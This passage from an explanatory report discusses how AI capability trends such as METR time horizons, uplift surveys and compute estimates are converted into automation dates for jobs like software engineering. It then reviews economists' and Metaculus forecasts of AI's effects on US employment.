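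log-odds of success = *α* + *δR* − *b* log₁₀ *T*

Here *T* is the time the task takes a person, *R* is the model's release date in years, and *α* is a constant. The log-odds fall by *b*, the size of the slope, when a task becomes ten times as long, and they rise by *δ* for each year later that a model is released.

Doubling the length of a task lowers the log-odds by *b* × log₁₀ 2. To restore the old success rate, AI has to improve by the same amount, and it improves by *δ* a year. The wait is therefore

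doubling time = *b* × log₁₀ 2 / *δ*

With a slope of 0.27, each doubling corresponds to only 0.27 × 0.301, or 0.081. A doubling time of 2.7 months then implies that *δ* is about 0.36 a year. At success rates near 60 or 70%, that is a gain of about 8 percentage points a year.

An example shows why there is no contradiction. Suppose a model succeeds on 70% of 1.5-hour tasks, and its successor a year later succeeds on 77% of them. At 2.7 months per doubling, the task length with a 70% success rate has grown from 1.5 hours to about 33. But by the same equation, the older model already succeeded on 62% of 33-hour tasks, so the successor needed to gain only 8 percentage points on them to reach 70%.

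The slope alone can therefore make the same progress look fast or slow. If *δ* stayed at 0.36 and the slope were 1.08, as in METR's data, the doubling time would be about 11 months. If the curve were almost flat, even a negligible improvement would give a doubling time of days. For this reason, Mertens and colleagues prefer to report the change in success rates.

Comparing doubling times across kinds of work is risky for the same reason. A shorter doubling time may mean that AI is improving faster at that work, or only that task length matters less there. Success rates avoid this problem, but they still don't give a single rate of improvement for paid work as a whole. The MIT study's yearly gain of 0.36 in log-odds is about 63 points on the Elo scale used for the RLI above. The RLI's record rose by the equivalent of 575 points between October 2025 and November 2026, roughly nine times as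 fast. The RLI figures cover a later period and include gains from better scaffolds. The RLI's agents could also use software, while the models in the MIT study could only write a short answer.

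## Can a capability trend be converted into a date for a job?

If a forecaster knew how long a time horizon AI needs for a particular job, the date would follow from the current horizon and the doubling time:

delay = doubling time × log₂(horizon the job requires / horizon now)

The logarithm counts doublings. A job that requires eight times the current horizon is three doublings away, or one year if each doubling takes four months. A forecaster can also start from the Epoch Capabilities Index. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. At 15 points a year, that is three doublings a year, so the two scales give about the same pace.

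### From 12 hours to a working month

Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026. Suppose a job requires a horizon of 167 hours, the working month that Kwa and colleagues used as their threshold. Suppose also that AI's horizon in this work is 100 times shorter than in software, the upper end of METR's estimate for operating a computer by sight, and that the employer needs AI to succeed 80% of the time instead of 50%.

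| Condition | Ratio of horizons | Doublings | Added wait at 4 months each | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A working month instead of 12 hours | 13.9 | 3.8 | 15 months | mid-2027 |
| Horizons 100 times shorter in this work | 100 | 6.6 | 27 months | summer 2029 |
| 80% success instead of 50% | 10.7 | 3.4 | 14 months | late 2030 |

The last row uses the ratio between Claude Opus 4.5's 50% and 80% horizons on METR's old tasks, which were 4 hours 49 minutes and 27 minutes. The final date moves from late 2030 to 2033 with METR's long-run doubling time of 196 days, or to mid-2029 with its doubling time of 89 days for the period since 2024.

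The table is a calculation rather than a forecast. It assumes that the doubling time stays the same for almost 14 doublings, nearly twice as many as separate GPT-4 from Opus 4.6. It also assumes that the gap between kinds of work and the gap between 50% and 80% success rates both stay fixed, and that they multiply. If mouse-clicking errors cause part of both gaps, the table counts them twice. The starting point is also uncertain, since METR's interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, which could make every date five months later or ten months earlier.

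The first row can already be roughly checked. Starting from 12 hours in February 2026, a four-month doubling time gives 40 hours by September. METR published results from its new tasks in November, and *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. That fits the projection well, but METR had changed its tasks in between, so the agreement could be partly luck.

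None of this tests the most important assumption, that a one-month horizon is enough for the job. Kwa and colleagues didn't claim to have measured what any occupation requires.

### How long a horizon does a software engineer need?

The AI Futures Project, the research group behind *AI 2027*, has made the most detailed attempt to convert a capability trend into a date for one occupation. Its milestone is the automated coder, which the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines as the point when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

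The company is choosing between using only AI and using only people, but it might get the best results from using both. It could therefore pass the milestone and still have good reasons to employ engineers, so the milestone isn't quite the same as AI being able to do the whole occupation.

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) introduced a version in which the forecaster first guesses the 80% horizon an automated coder would need. The model converts this into effective compute, which is the computing power used for training, adjusted for better algorithms. It then projects when developers will reach that level, accounting for AI that speeds up its own development.

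The forecasters disagree widely about the required horizon. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, put it at three years of human work and lowered it to one year in April 2026. His colleague Eli Lifland put it at 125 years, which is longer than anyone's career, presumably to allow for the gap between METR's tidy tasks and real engineering. A reader commenting on the project's model argued that ten years would be ample, because someone who spends a quarter of a 40-year career on engineering does only ten years of it. The reader suspected that one month might be enough.

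The table shows how much these guesses matter. It starts from an 80% horizon of one hour in February 2026, roughly that of Opus 4.6. The last column assumes that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, a figure chosen only for illustration.

| Required 80% horizon | Doublings | Date if every doubling takes 4 months | Date if doublings get 10% shorter each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 7.4 | mid-2028 | late 2027 |
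| 1 year | 11.0 | late 2029 | mid-2028 |
| 3 years | 12.6 | spring 2030 | summer 2028 |
| 10 years | 14.3 | late 2030 | autumn 2028 |
| 125 years | 17.9 | early 2032 | end of 2028 |

If the doubling time is constant, the different guesses of the required horizon give dates that span three and a half years. If each doubling takes less time than the last, the dates span only about one year, because the horizon would become infinite after 40 months and would pass every finite requirement before then. The shape of the trend can therefore matter even more than the required horizon.

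Kokotajlo and his colleagues expect each doubling to take less time than the last. They argue that if AI eventually outperforms people on tasks of every length, its horizon must become infinite at some finite date. The reader who suggested ten years, a physicist, replied that AI doesn't need an infinite horizon to be superhuman, since chess programs are far better than any person and still can't solve infinitely long puzzles. Another commenter defended the idea of an infinite horizon, noting that people can do things a mouse couldn't do in any amount of time. The project accepted that a forecaster could reasonably combine a constant doubling time with a lower requirement. A few years of data on fairly short tasks can't show which combination is right.

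Kokotajlo lowered his requirement from three years to one because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That is a sensible reason to change a guess, but it isn't a measurement of what engineers do. Reaching the lower requirement takes 1.6 fewer doublings, or about six months less. His median date for the automated coder moved by more than a year, from late 2029 to mid-2028. The project had also shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, which removes more than 16 months over 11 doublings. The growth rate therefore probably mattered more than the requirement.

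One commenter objected that METR had used simple scaffolds, whereas an AI company would use the best it could build. A good scaffold splits a long task into parts, checks each part and saves the results, so a model with a fairly short horizon might manage the whole task. The project agreed that this could justify a somewhat lower horizon requirement, but said METR had since tried other scaffolds, including Claude Code, and was more confident in its results.

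### Measuring the speed-up instead

By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had become less confident in using the horizon to link capability to work. They wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that they didn't know what horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. They now prefer uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies.

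An uplift of 1 means no speed-up, so they assume that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. The conversion formula keeps the same form:

delay = doubling time × log₂((uplift required − 1) / (uplift now − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20. These give log₂ 19, or 4.2, doublings and put the arrival of the automated coder in May 2028. Changing one estimate at a time shows which now contributes most to the uncertainty in that date.

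| Uplift in August 2026 | Uplift required | Date of automated coder |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | May 2028 |
| 2 | 32 | September 2028 |
| 1.04 | 20 | spring 2030 |
| 4 | 20 | September 2027 |

Using the full model's requirement of 32 instead of 20 makes the date less than four months later. The current uplift should be easier to estimate, but the two values for it, 1.04 and 4, put the date two and a half years apart. The 1.04 comes from METR's follow-up trial with developers, and Kokotajlo treats it as something like a lower bound. The 4 comes from a survey of Anthropic's staff in April 2026.

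The doubling time also relies heavily on surveys. Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of 1.25 in one survey and 4 in another seven months later, which would mean a doubling about every two months. But the first figure is a median among 30 heavy users of Claude Code, and the second is a geometric mean, so they aren't directly comparable. The forecasters also adjusted for a model that was above Anthropic's usual trend, which lengthened the doubling time to about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo chose five months partly in deference to colleagues who thought progress was slower.

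There is good reason to distrust such surveys. The developers in METR's first trial thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. By October, some Anthropic employees estimated in informal polls that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR considered those estimates very weak evidence because employees had given them little thought and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

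The forecasters' third method uses revenue. So far, the leading AI company's annualized revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The AI Futures Project extends that trend to the revenue it guesses such a company would earn once it had an automated coder. Revenue is easy to measure, but it depends on things like profit margins and how much computing power the company uses to serve customers, as well as AI capability.

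All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as a reason for more confidence. The similarity would be stronger evidence if the methods were independent, but the same people chose the uncertain numbers in each, and they acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

### How stable are the dates?

The project's median dates for the automated coder changed a lot during 2026.

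| Forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the April update | late 2029 | early 2032 | |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |

The August medians are more than two years apart, though all three forecasters used the same model. Their ranges are wider still. Kokotajlo's 80% range ran from January 2027 to April 2030, and Lifland's from June 2027 to October 2070. All these dates assume that AI development goes as fast as technically feasible.

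The forecasts moved again in November, after METR's report on Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI was speeding up Anthropic's overall progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, which was the most aggressive. The group now thinks a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, meaning that a company would then rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.

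They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. This forecast covers accountants and lawyers but isn't based on any measurement of accounting or law. It assumes that automated AI researchers would quickly build AI that is better at everything else. If they could, the requirements of individual jobs would hardly matter, because AI would meet nearly all of them within a short time. But if some jobs need data that AI can only collect slowly in real workplaces, automating AI research wouldn't remove that delay.

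In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the update but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. According to Infobae, METR warned that Anthropic's index measures tasks that are easy to verify and might exaggerate the real improvement. METR added that progress might speed up further as AI automates more research.

### From computing power to a share of tasks

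Some forecasters start from computing power instead of test results. Erdil describes an early example by the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who estimated in 1999 that the human brain performs about 10^16 operations a second. Kurzweil took this as the computing power required for human-level AI and used the historical growth in chips' computing power to predict that it would arrive in 2029.

Developers have already met one requirement of this kind. By Erdil's estimate, a person's brain performs about 10^24 calculations by the age of 30, and the largest AI training runs exceeded that around 2023. Because AI's learning algorithms are still worse than the brain's, a forecaster who uses the brain as a standard has to guess how much more computation would make up for the difference.

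Tom Davidson's report *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), written for the funder Open Philanthropy, makes that guess explicit. His central estimate of the effective compute needed to train AI that can do every cognitive task was 10^36 calculations using the algorithms of the early 2020s. He estimated that training AI that can do 20% of those tasks, measured by their economic value, would take 10,000 times less. He called this difference the effective FLOP gap (a FLOP is one calculation).

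The time between 20% and 100% is then

time to cross the gap = gap in powers of ten / powers of ten gained per year

Ho and colleagues' estimates imply that effective compute grows about 27-fold a year, because each year computing power grows 4.5-fold and algorithms need roughly a sixth as much of it to do the same work. That is 1.43 powers of ten a year, so a gap of two powers of ten would take 1.4 years to cross, a gap of four would take 2.8, and a gap of eight would take 5.6. Davidson's full model is more complicated, because investment changes over time and AI speeds up research as it takes over more tasks.

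The first number comes largely from comparisons between AI and the human brain. For the second, Davidson used indirect evidence, such as how ability varies with brain size in people and animals and with model size in AI. Nobody had measured how much computing power AI needs to do successive shares of human work. His estimates are reasoned guesses, but he keeps them separate from the growth rate, so a critic can change either one independently.

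Epoch AI's *GATE: An Integrated Assessment Model for AI Automation* (Erdil and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar link in a model of the whole economy. As effective compute grows, AI becomes able to do a larger share of tasks. Running the AI also uses computing power, so while chips are scarce, people may still do tasks that AI could do. Automation raises output, and investors can spend part of the extra output on more chips and research. In GATE, too, the critical parameters are the amount of effective compute at which AI can do all tasks and the path towards that point. These are assumptions that users can change, not workplace measurements.

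Both models treat tasks as points on an abstract scale of difficulty. A forecaster can use them to estimate when AI might do 60% of all tasks, but not to tell whether settling a payroll discrepancy is in the first 60% or the last 1%. The models clearly give a date for a particular occupation only at 100%, when AI can do every task in every occupation.

### Which jobs have a usable scale?

Software engineering is the job best suited to converting a trend into a date. METR has timed people on many software tasks, automatic tests can check much of the work within minutes, and AI developers can use the same tests to train models. Researchers have also measured some differences between benchmarks and real engineering, such as the sevenfold gap between passing tests and satisfying a project's maintainers. A forecaster who is wrong can find out within months, as the AI Futures Project did several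 times in 2026.

The trend's starting point is disputed. Using data from inside two AI companies, Naam estimates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on the Epoch Capabilities Index were 33 and 41 times longer. If those ratios stayed constant, correcting for them would delay the forecast date by just over five doublings, or about 21 months if each doubling takes four months. If the gap is growing, as Naam finds, a fixed correction is too small. His OpenAI figure is also uncertain because it includes his own adjustment for ambiguous or impossible tasks.

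An average can also hide large differences within one job. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing software that runs and serves its models. Differences in task length may explain some of this gap. Someone forecasting when AI can do the whole job still needs the trend for the part AI does worst, not the average.

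For freelance projects with a written brief, a forecaster doesn't have to guess the required horizon, because the Remote Labor Index already requires work that a reasonable client would accept. Passing 90% of projects, for example, would take an Elo score 382 points above the professional's, and the November record was 61 points below the professional's. At 57 points a month, the pace since July, AI would get there in about eight months, around July 2027.

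Earlier data would have given very different dates. Extending the pace between October 2025 and February 2026 on the same scale gave mid-2029, while extending a straight line through the percentages gave late 2042. Erdil had warned against the straight-line method in 2025, noting that for remote work it might put the date decades away. The newer date is also uncertain because the testers improved the scaffold during the year and the last 10% of projects may need abilities that are improving more slowly.

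Converting a capability trend into a date is harder to justify for work that depends on judgment. According to Newsroom America, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, which was among METR's new tasks. Reinforcement learning is also difficult to use where success is vague or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. Much of management is like this, so forecasters have no strong reason to apply the software doubling time to managers' work.

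For most other occupations, the required level is a guess. Suppose a forecaster thinks the payroll clerk's job needs a horizon of between one week and ten years, and that AI's horizon in this work could be as long as its software horizon or as short as a hundredth of it. Together, these ranges cover 15.6 doublings. Even if the forecaster knew that every doubling would take exactly four months, the possible dates would still span more than five years. At 196 days per doubling, they would span more than eight years.

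Better measurements could narrow that range. Researchers could give several generations of AI the same discrepancies that clerks have already settled, with access to the same records and people the clerks had, and measure how quickly the success rate rises. For nursing, they would also need a way to test physical care and conversations with patients. Until someone takes these measurements, the formula can show how much a date depends on each assumption, but not what the job requires.

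## How much do forecasters expect faster capability growth to change employment?

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked separately about how capable AI will become and how employers, customers and governments will respond. Many forecasts of AI's economic effects combine guesses about the two.

The survey ran between October 2025 and February 2026 and covered 69 economists, 27 people at AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Respondents spent an average of eight hours on it. Only about 3% of the experts contacted finished the survey, so the economists' answers were weighted to match the experience and location of everyone invited.

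Each respondent gave a probability for three scenarios of what AI will be able to do by the end of 2030.

| Scenario | Examples of what AI can do | Economists | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Half of the freelance software jobs that take a person a day | 39% | 45% | 41% |
| Moderate | Almost all freelance software jobs that take five days; driving a taxi anywhere a person can | 47% | 42% | 41% |
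| Rapid | Outperform all freelance software engineers, paralegals, customer service agents and clerical workers; help in any home or factory | 14% | 13% | 18% |

AI counted as having an ability only if it could match people on cost and reliability, even if nobody used it for that purpose. The rapid scenario therefore assumes that AI can do several whole occupations. A quarter of the economists gave this scenario a probability of 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more.

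These probabilities predate most of the progress of 2026. GPT-6 Astra can reportedly complete tasks that take a person about a working week, the task length in the moderate scenario, but that doesn't mean it succeeds on almost all of them.

### Growth and participation with and without rapid progress

Respondents then forecast the US economy under each scenario and gave an overall forecast that took all of them into account. The table shows the economists' median forecasts. The labor force participation rate is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one.

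| | Recent level | 2030, overall | 2030, if rapid | 2050, overall | 2050, if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual GDP growth | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Labor force participation | 62.6% | 61% | about 59% | 58.3% | 55% |
| Unemployment | about 4% | 5% | 6% | 5% | 6% |
| Working hours in which people use generative AI | 3% | 10% | 24% | 40% | 62% |

So even if AI could do the work of every paralegal and clerk by 2030, economists would expect participation to be only about two percentage points lower than under slow progress. This is partly because, even with AI that capable, they expect people to work more than three quarters of their hours without any help from generative AI (last row).

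By 2050 the difference in labor force participation between slow and rapid progress grows to 4.2 percentage points (59.2% against 55%). Karger and colleagues multiply this by about 270 million American adults to get 11 million fewer people in the labor force, which they round to 10 million lost jobs. But participation doesn't fall when someone loses a job and keeps looking for another. If we combine the median participation and unemployment forecasts, about 56% of adults would have a job in 2050 under slow progress and 52% under rapid progress, a difference of roughly 12 million people.

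The medians also don't show how unsure the economists are. The summary of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* gives the economists' 80% interval for labor force participation in 2050 under rapid progress as 45.5% to 61%. The upper end is close to today's rate, while the lower end would mean that tens of millions of people had left the labor force.

Economists don't seem to expect the occupations most exposed to AI to shrink first. Karger and colleagues asked them which occupations would grow by 2030 and found no relationship between their answers and the exposure scores from *GPTs are GPTs*.

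### Do economists disagree about AI or about its effects?

Two economists might forecast different participation rates because they disagree about how likely rapid AI progress is, or because they disagree about what employers would do with it. The economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that people disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they disagree about how fast AI will improve. Karger and colleagues tested this by splitting the variance of the economists' forecasts into four parts.

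| Source of variance | GDP growth in 2030 | Participation in 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty within a scenario | 78.7% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement between economists within a scenario | 16.1% | 39.7% |
| Each economist's own uncertainty between scenarios | 4.9% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement between economists about the scenarios | 0.3% | 0.2% |

On these figures, economists disagree far more about the effects of a given level of AI than about which level will arrive.

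The scenarios matter little because economists are so unsure about growth within each one. If rapid progress has probability *p* and changes expected growth by *d* percentage points, the difference between scenarios adds *p*(1 − *p*)*d*² to the variance. With a probability of 14% and a difference of about one point, that is roughly 0.12, or about 5% of the total variance of 2.23. Even if rapid progress had a 50% probability, the share would be only about 8%.

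The method probably understates disagreement about capability, though. It merges the slow and moderate scenarios, so disagreement about which of the two will happen counts as disagreement within a scenario, which the method attributes to economics. The scenarios also describe AI only in 2030, so if two economists agree about 2030 but expect very different AI in 2050, the method attributes that difference to economics too. Respondents may also have pictured different abilities under the same label, although their written explanations suggest that most had similar abilities in mind.

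Other results support the main finding without relying on this calculation. AI experts and economists thought moderate or rapid progress was about equally likely (62% and 61%), but under rapid progress the AI experts expected 5.3% growth for 2050, while the economists expected 3.5%. In February 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's regular expert panel thought rapid progress was more likely than the earlier respondents had, but its economic forecasts were about the same.

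### What stands between a feasible job and a lost one?

The scenarios required AI to be as cheap as a person, so running costs can't explain the small effects in the survey. But a firm also has to pay to switch to AI, which may include running the old and new systems side by side until it trusts the new one.

Firms that don't make the change may lose business to new competitors built around AI, but that also takes time. Patrick Molgaard, a forecaster quoted in Metaculus' *Introducing the Labor Automation Forecasting Hub*, gives the example of photo processing workers. Their number took five years to halve, from 2010 to 2015, although digital cameras had already made most of their work unnecessary.

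Law and liability can keep a person in a job that AI could do, as they partly do for radiologists. In *The AI Labor Debate*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Tawil (2026) expects firms to keep people checking AI's work in law, medicine and finance, where mistakes are expensive. Customers may also prefer a person. Teachers have high exposure scores, but Metaculus forecasters expect parents and schools to want human teachers.

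Employment also depends on how much more people buy when AI makes something cheaper. Suppose that labor is the only cost, that firms pass all their savings on to customers, and that the labor needed for each unit falls to a fraction *m* of what it was. If *ε* is the price elasticity of demand (roughly, the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%), employment changes by a factor of

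*m*^(1 − *ε*)

If AI halves the labor needed per unit of output, employment falls by 29% when the price elasticity of demand is 0.5, stays the same when it is 1, and rises by 41% when it is 1.5. In Tawil's example, four self-checkout machines and one attendant replace four cashiers. Automatic checkout doesn't lead shoppers to buy more groceries, so cashier jobs disappear.

Rising demand protects workers only while the work still requires some human labor, so employment in an occupation with elastic demand could keep growing until shortly before AI can do all of the work.

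People who lose one kind of work may find another that didn't exist before. Tawil reports that 60% of jobs in 2018 were in professions that didn't exist in 1940. But that change took 78 years, so it doesn't show that new work would appear quickly enough if AI took over many jobs in ten years. AI might also learn the new tasks soon after people did.

### Are young workers already losing jobs to AI?

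Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, looked for early effects in records from ADP, the largest US payroll software provider. They found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI had fallen 16% relative to less exposed occupations, after adjusting for changes at each firm. Employment of experienced workers had stayed stable.

The August 2026 revision put the gap at 19%, according to The Indian Express' *Entry-level employment falls 19% in most AI-exposed jobs, Stanford study finds*. Young people's employment fell by about 11% in the most exposed 40% of jobs and grew by 10% in the rest. These two changes alone produce the gap (0.89/1.10 = 0.81), so the 19% is not the share of jobs that disappeared. The gap comes mainly from firms hiring fewer young people, and total employment differed little or not at all between the most and least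 exposed jobs.

InfoCom's *Stanford* (2026), a Greek news report, says the researchers tested other explanations. The gap remained when they left out technology firms and computing jobs, and when they accounted for remote work and sensitivity to interest rates. It also kept widening until mid-2026, well after interest rates had peaked. But it shrank when they accounted for education, and some of the differences had begun before generative AI was widespread. The gap is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. The researchers describe their results as patterns, not as estimates of what AI caused.

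If AI were the cause, we might expect the largest changes at firms that use it most. Karger and colleagues report that Humlum and Vestergaard found similar declines among young workers in Denmark, but no strong link to whether their employers had adopted generative AI. In France, *Generative AI*, by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations, but that total employment at firms reporting intensive AI use didn't differ significantly from that at other firms. Fewer people were also leaving their jobs, so lower hiring didn't necessarily mean smaller staffs. These results weaken the case that AI is the cause but don't rule it out, since a firm could put off hiring because it expects to use AI later.

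Unemployment data shows even less of an effect. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) found no unusual rise in graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026, even when they counted people who wanted a job but weren't looking for one. This could fit with the payroll data if young people who can't get exposed jobs are taking other work. Their unemployment would then stay low, but some might earn less or use less of what they learned.

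Call centers may be the clearest case of jobs already disappearing. IBTimes UK's *AI Job Shock Hits Young Workers First* reports a Goldman Sachs estimate that call-center employment is below its earlier trend by 39% in the US, 33% in Canada and 27% in Germany. Goldman Sachs warns that the link between AI exposure and employment doesn't prove that AI alone was responsible. Firms may also have moved some of this work abroad or to self-service websites.

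### How quickly will AI agents spread?

Forecasters who agree about all this data can still disagree about the next ten years. Tawil places the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor in a group that expects AI to displace workers gradually, over several decades or longer. This group thinks that AI systems are too unreliable, handle unusual cases badly and don't learn enough on the job, and that organizations are slow to change. Faster capability growth could remove the first three obstacles, which are limits on what AI can do, but organizations' slowness to change is purely about adoption.

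The historical evidence for slow adoption is good. Economists in the survey by Karger and colleagues pointed out that electricity, cars and personal computers all took decades to produce measurable productivity gains. Firms had to reorganize their work around each one.

The opposing group, in which Tawil includes Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and the economist Anton Korinek, thinks employers will adopt capable AI much faster. An agent can work day and night, and a law firm that bills more than $1,000 an hour has a strong incentive to use one. If agents become able to join a firm like remote employees, reading its documents and asking colleagues questions, the firm may not need to reorganize much before it benefits.

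Both sides can cite current figures on AI use, because AI has spread quickly to many people but seems to have taken over little of their work so far. Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention a survey in which 46% of American adults used language models at work by mid-2025, less than three years after ChatGPT came out. But Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* reports that only 15% of workers used AI daily in May 2026. Karger and colleagues used an estimate that generative AI assisted about 3% of working hours in 2024, which is the most relevant of these figures to employment but also the oldest.

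Even where people use AI heavily, their results may improve less than the amount of work they produce. For example, Anthropic merges eight times as much code per day as it used to, but METR found that the company was improving its models only about twice as fast as before. The two figures cover different periods, but they suggest that writing code was only one of the limits on the company's progress.

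The historical examples would be a poor guide if AI agents could do most of the work of deploying themselves, but no one has shown that they can do this in an ordinary firm. For now, the slow view has better evidence about how organizations behave, while the fast view relies more on abilities that AI doesn't yet have reliably. The slow view is therefore a reasonable guide to the next few years, but it would be less useful in a world like the rapid scenario.

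### Turning capability into unemployment with a model

Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, use equations to model the steps between AI capability and employment for the years to 2030. They published the model through the Anthropic Institute, which an AI company runs, but say the views are their own.

A forecaster using the model has to choose five things about AI:

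- how many tasks AI affects
- how widely firms use it for those tasks
- how much it raises productivity on each
- how much of its use replaces people instead of assisting them
- how many new tasks for people appear for each task that AI takes over

Capability growth mainly determines the first and third of these. Two identical capability forecasts can therefore lead to very different employment forecasts.

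In the model, firms give each piece of work to whichever is cheaper, a person or a machine. Some firms may use AI to review contracts while others still use lawyers. As AI takes over more office and professional work, firms need fewer people for it, and wages for that work fall relative to other jobs. If firms are slow to lower wages, they employ fewer people instead. Unemployment rises because people who lose their jobs need time to find work elsewhere, and a software engineer can't easily become an electrician.

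Korinek and colleagues estimate AI's economic effects under three sets of assumptions. With modest change, AI raises unemployment by a tenth of a percentage point by 2030. With substantial change, GDP is 8.3% higher than it would have been without AI. With extreme change, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work, GDP grows by 15% a year, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed.

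The extreme case is far outside what most economists expect, even if AI progresses rapidly. Their median growth forecast under rapid progress is 3.3%. Much of the difference probably comes from assumptions about adoption. Korinek and colleagues assume that AI will perform nearly half of cognitive work in 2030, whereas the surveyed economists expect people to use it in only 24% of their working hours.

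Korinek and colleagues give no probabilities, so their results aren't forecasts. They also leave out advances in robotics and the further job losses that could follow if unemployed people spend less. Nearly all the difference between their three cases appears after 2027, so the small effects of AI on total employment so far are consistent with all three.

### The Metaculus employment forecasts

The forecasting platform Metaculus collects continuously updated predictions about American employment. Anyone can take part, and five professional forecasters have to explain their reasoning. The table compares the median forecasts for 2035 as of June and October 2026, using the published statistics for Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* (2026). The last column gives the range from the 25th to the 75th percentile.

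| Change in employment, 2025 to 2035 | Forecast on 5 June | Forecast on 18 October | October range |
|---|---|---|---|
| All jobs | −2.0% | −3.3% | −12.8% to +3.5% |
| All jobs, if AI benchmark scores stagnate | −0.2% | −0.8% | −6.5% to +4.3% |
| Registered nurses | +10.6% | +13.3% | +1.0% to +30.9% |
| Restaurant servers | +8.2% | −6.2% | −18.6% to +8.2% |
| School teachers | −3.5% | −4.8% | −13.2% to +2.6% |
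| Lawyers and law clerks | −9.0% | −10.3% | −27.2% to +2.1% |
| Software developers | −8.1% | −11.0% | −31.1% to +6.2% |
| Financial specialists | −2.8% | −12.9% | −31.6% to +3.7% |

Some of these forecasts aren't very stable. The forecast for restaurant servers changed from growth to decline in four months, while the number of forecasters rose from 31 to 46. The new forecasters may explain part of the change.

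The forecast for software developers is cautious, considering how good AI already is at programming. One professional forecaster quoted in Metaculus' *Software Developers* thinks AI could be excellent at software development within two years without taking over all the jobs. Forecasters also expect developers' median hourly wage to rise by 13% by 2035. Pay could rise while the number of developers falls if AI took over the simpler work and the remaining developers became more productive.

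The second row of the table comes closest to isolating the effect of capability growth. Forecasters expect 3.3% fewer jobs in 2035 overall, compared with 0.8% fewer if AI stays at roughly its 2026 level. Further progress therefore accounts for about 2.5 percentage points of the expected decline. The effect they expect is probably somewhat larger, since the overall forecast allows for some chance of stagnation. The comparison is rough because different groups of people answered the two questions.

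Metaculus instead uses the Bureau of Labor Statistics' projection of about 3% growth as its baseline for a world with little AI. That would make the total effect of AI about six percentage points, but more than half of this difference remains even if AI stops improving. Some of what remains could come from firms making better use of the AI they already have, and some from forecasters being more pessimistic than the Bureau about population and the economy.

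The median forecast for 2030 is a decline in employment of only 0.7%, although forecasters expect 53% of workers to use AI daily by then. In June the median forecast was a 0.8% decline, so it hardly changed even though GPT-6 Astra set several capability records between the two forecasts.
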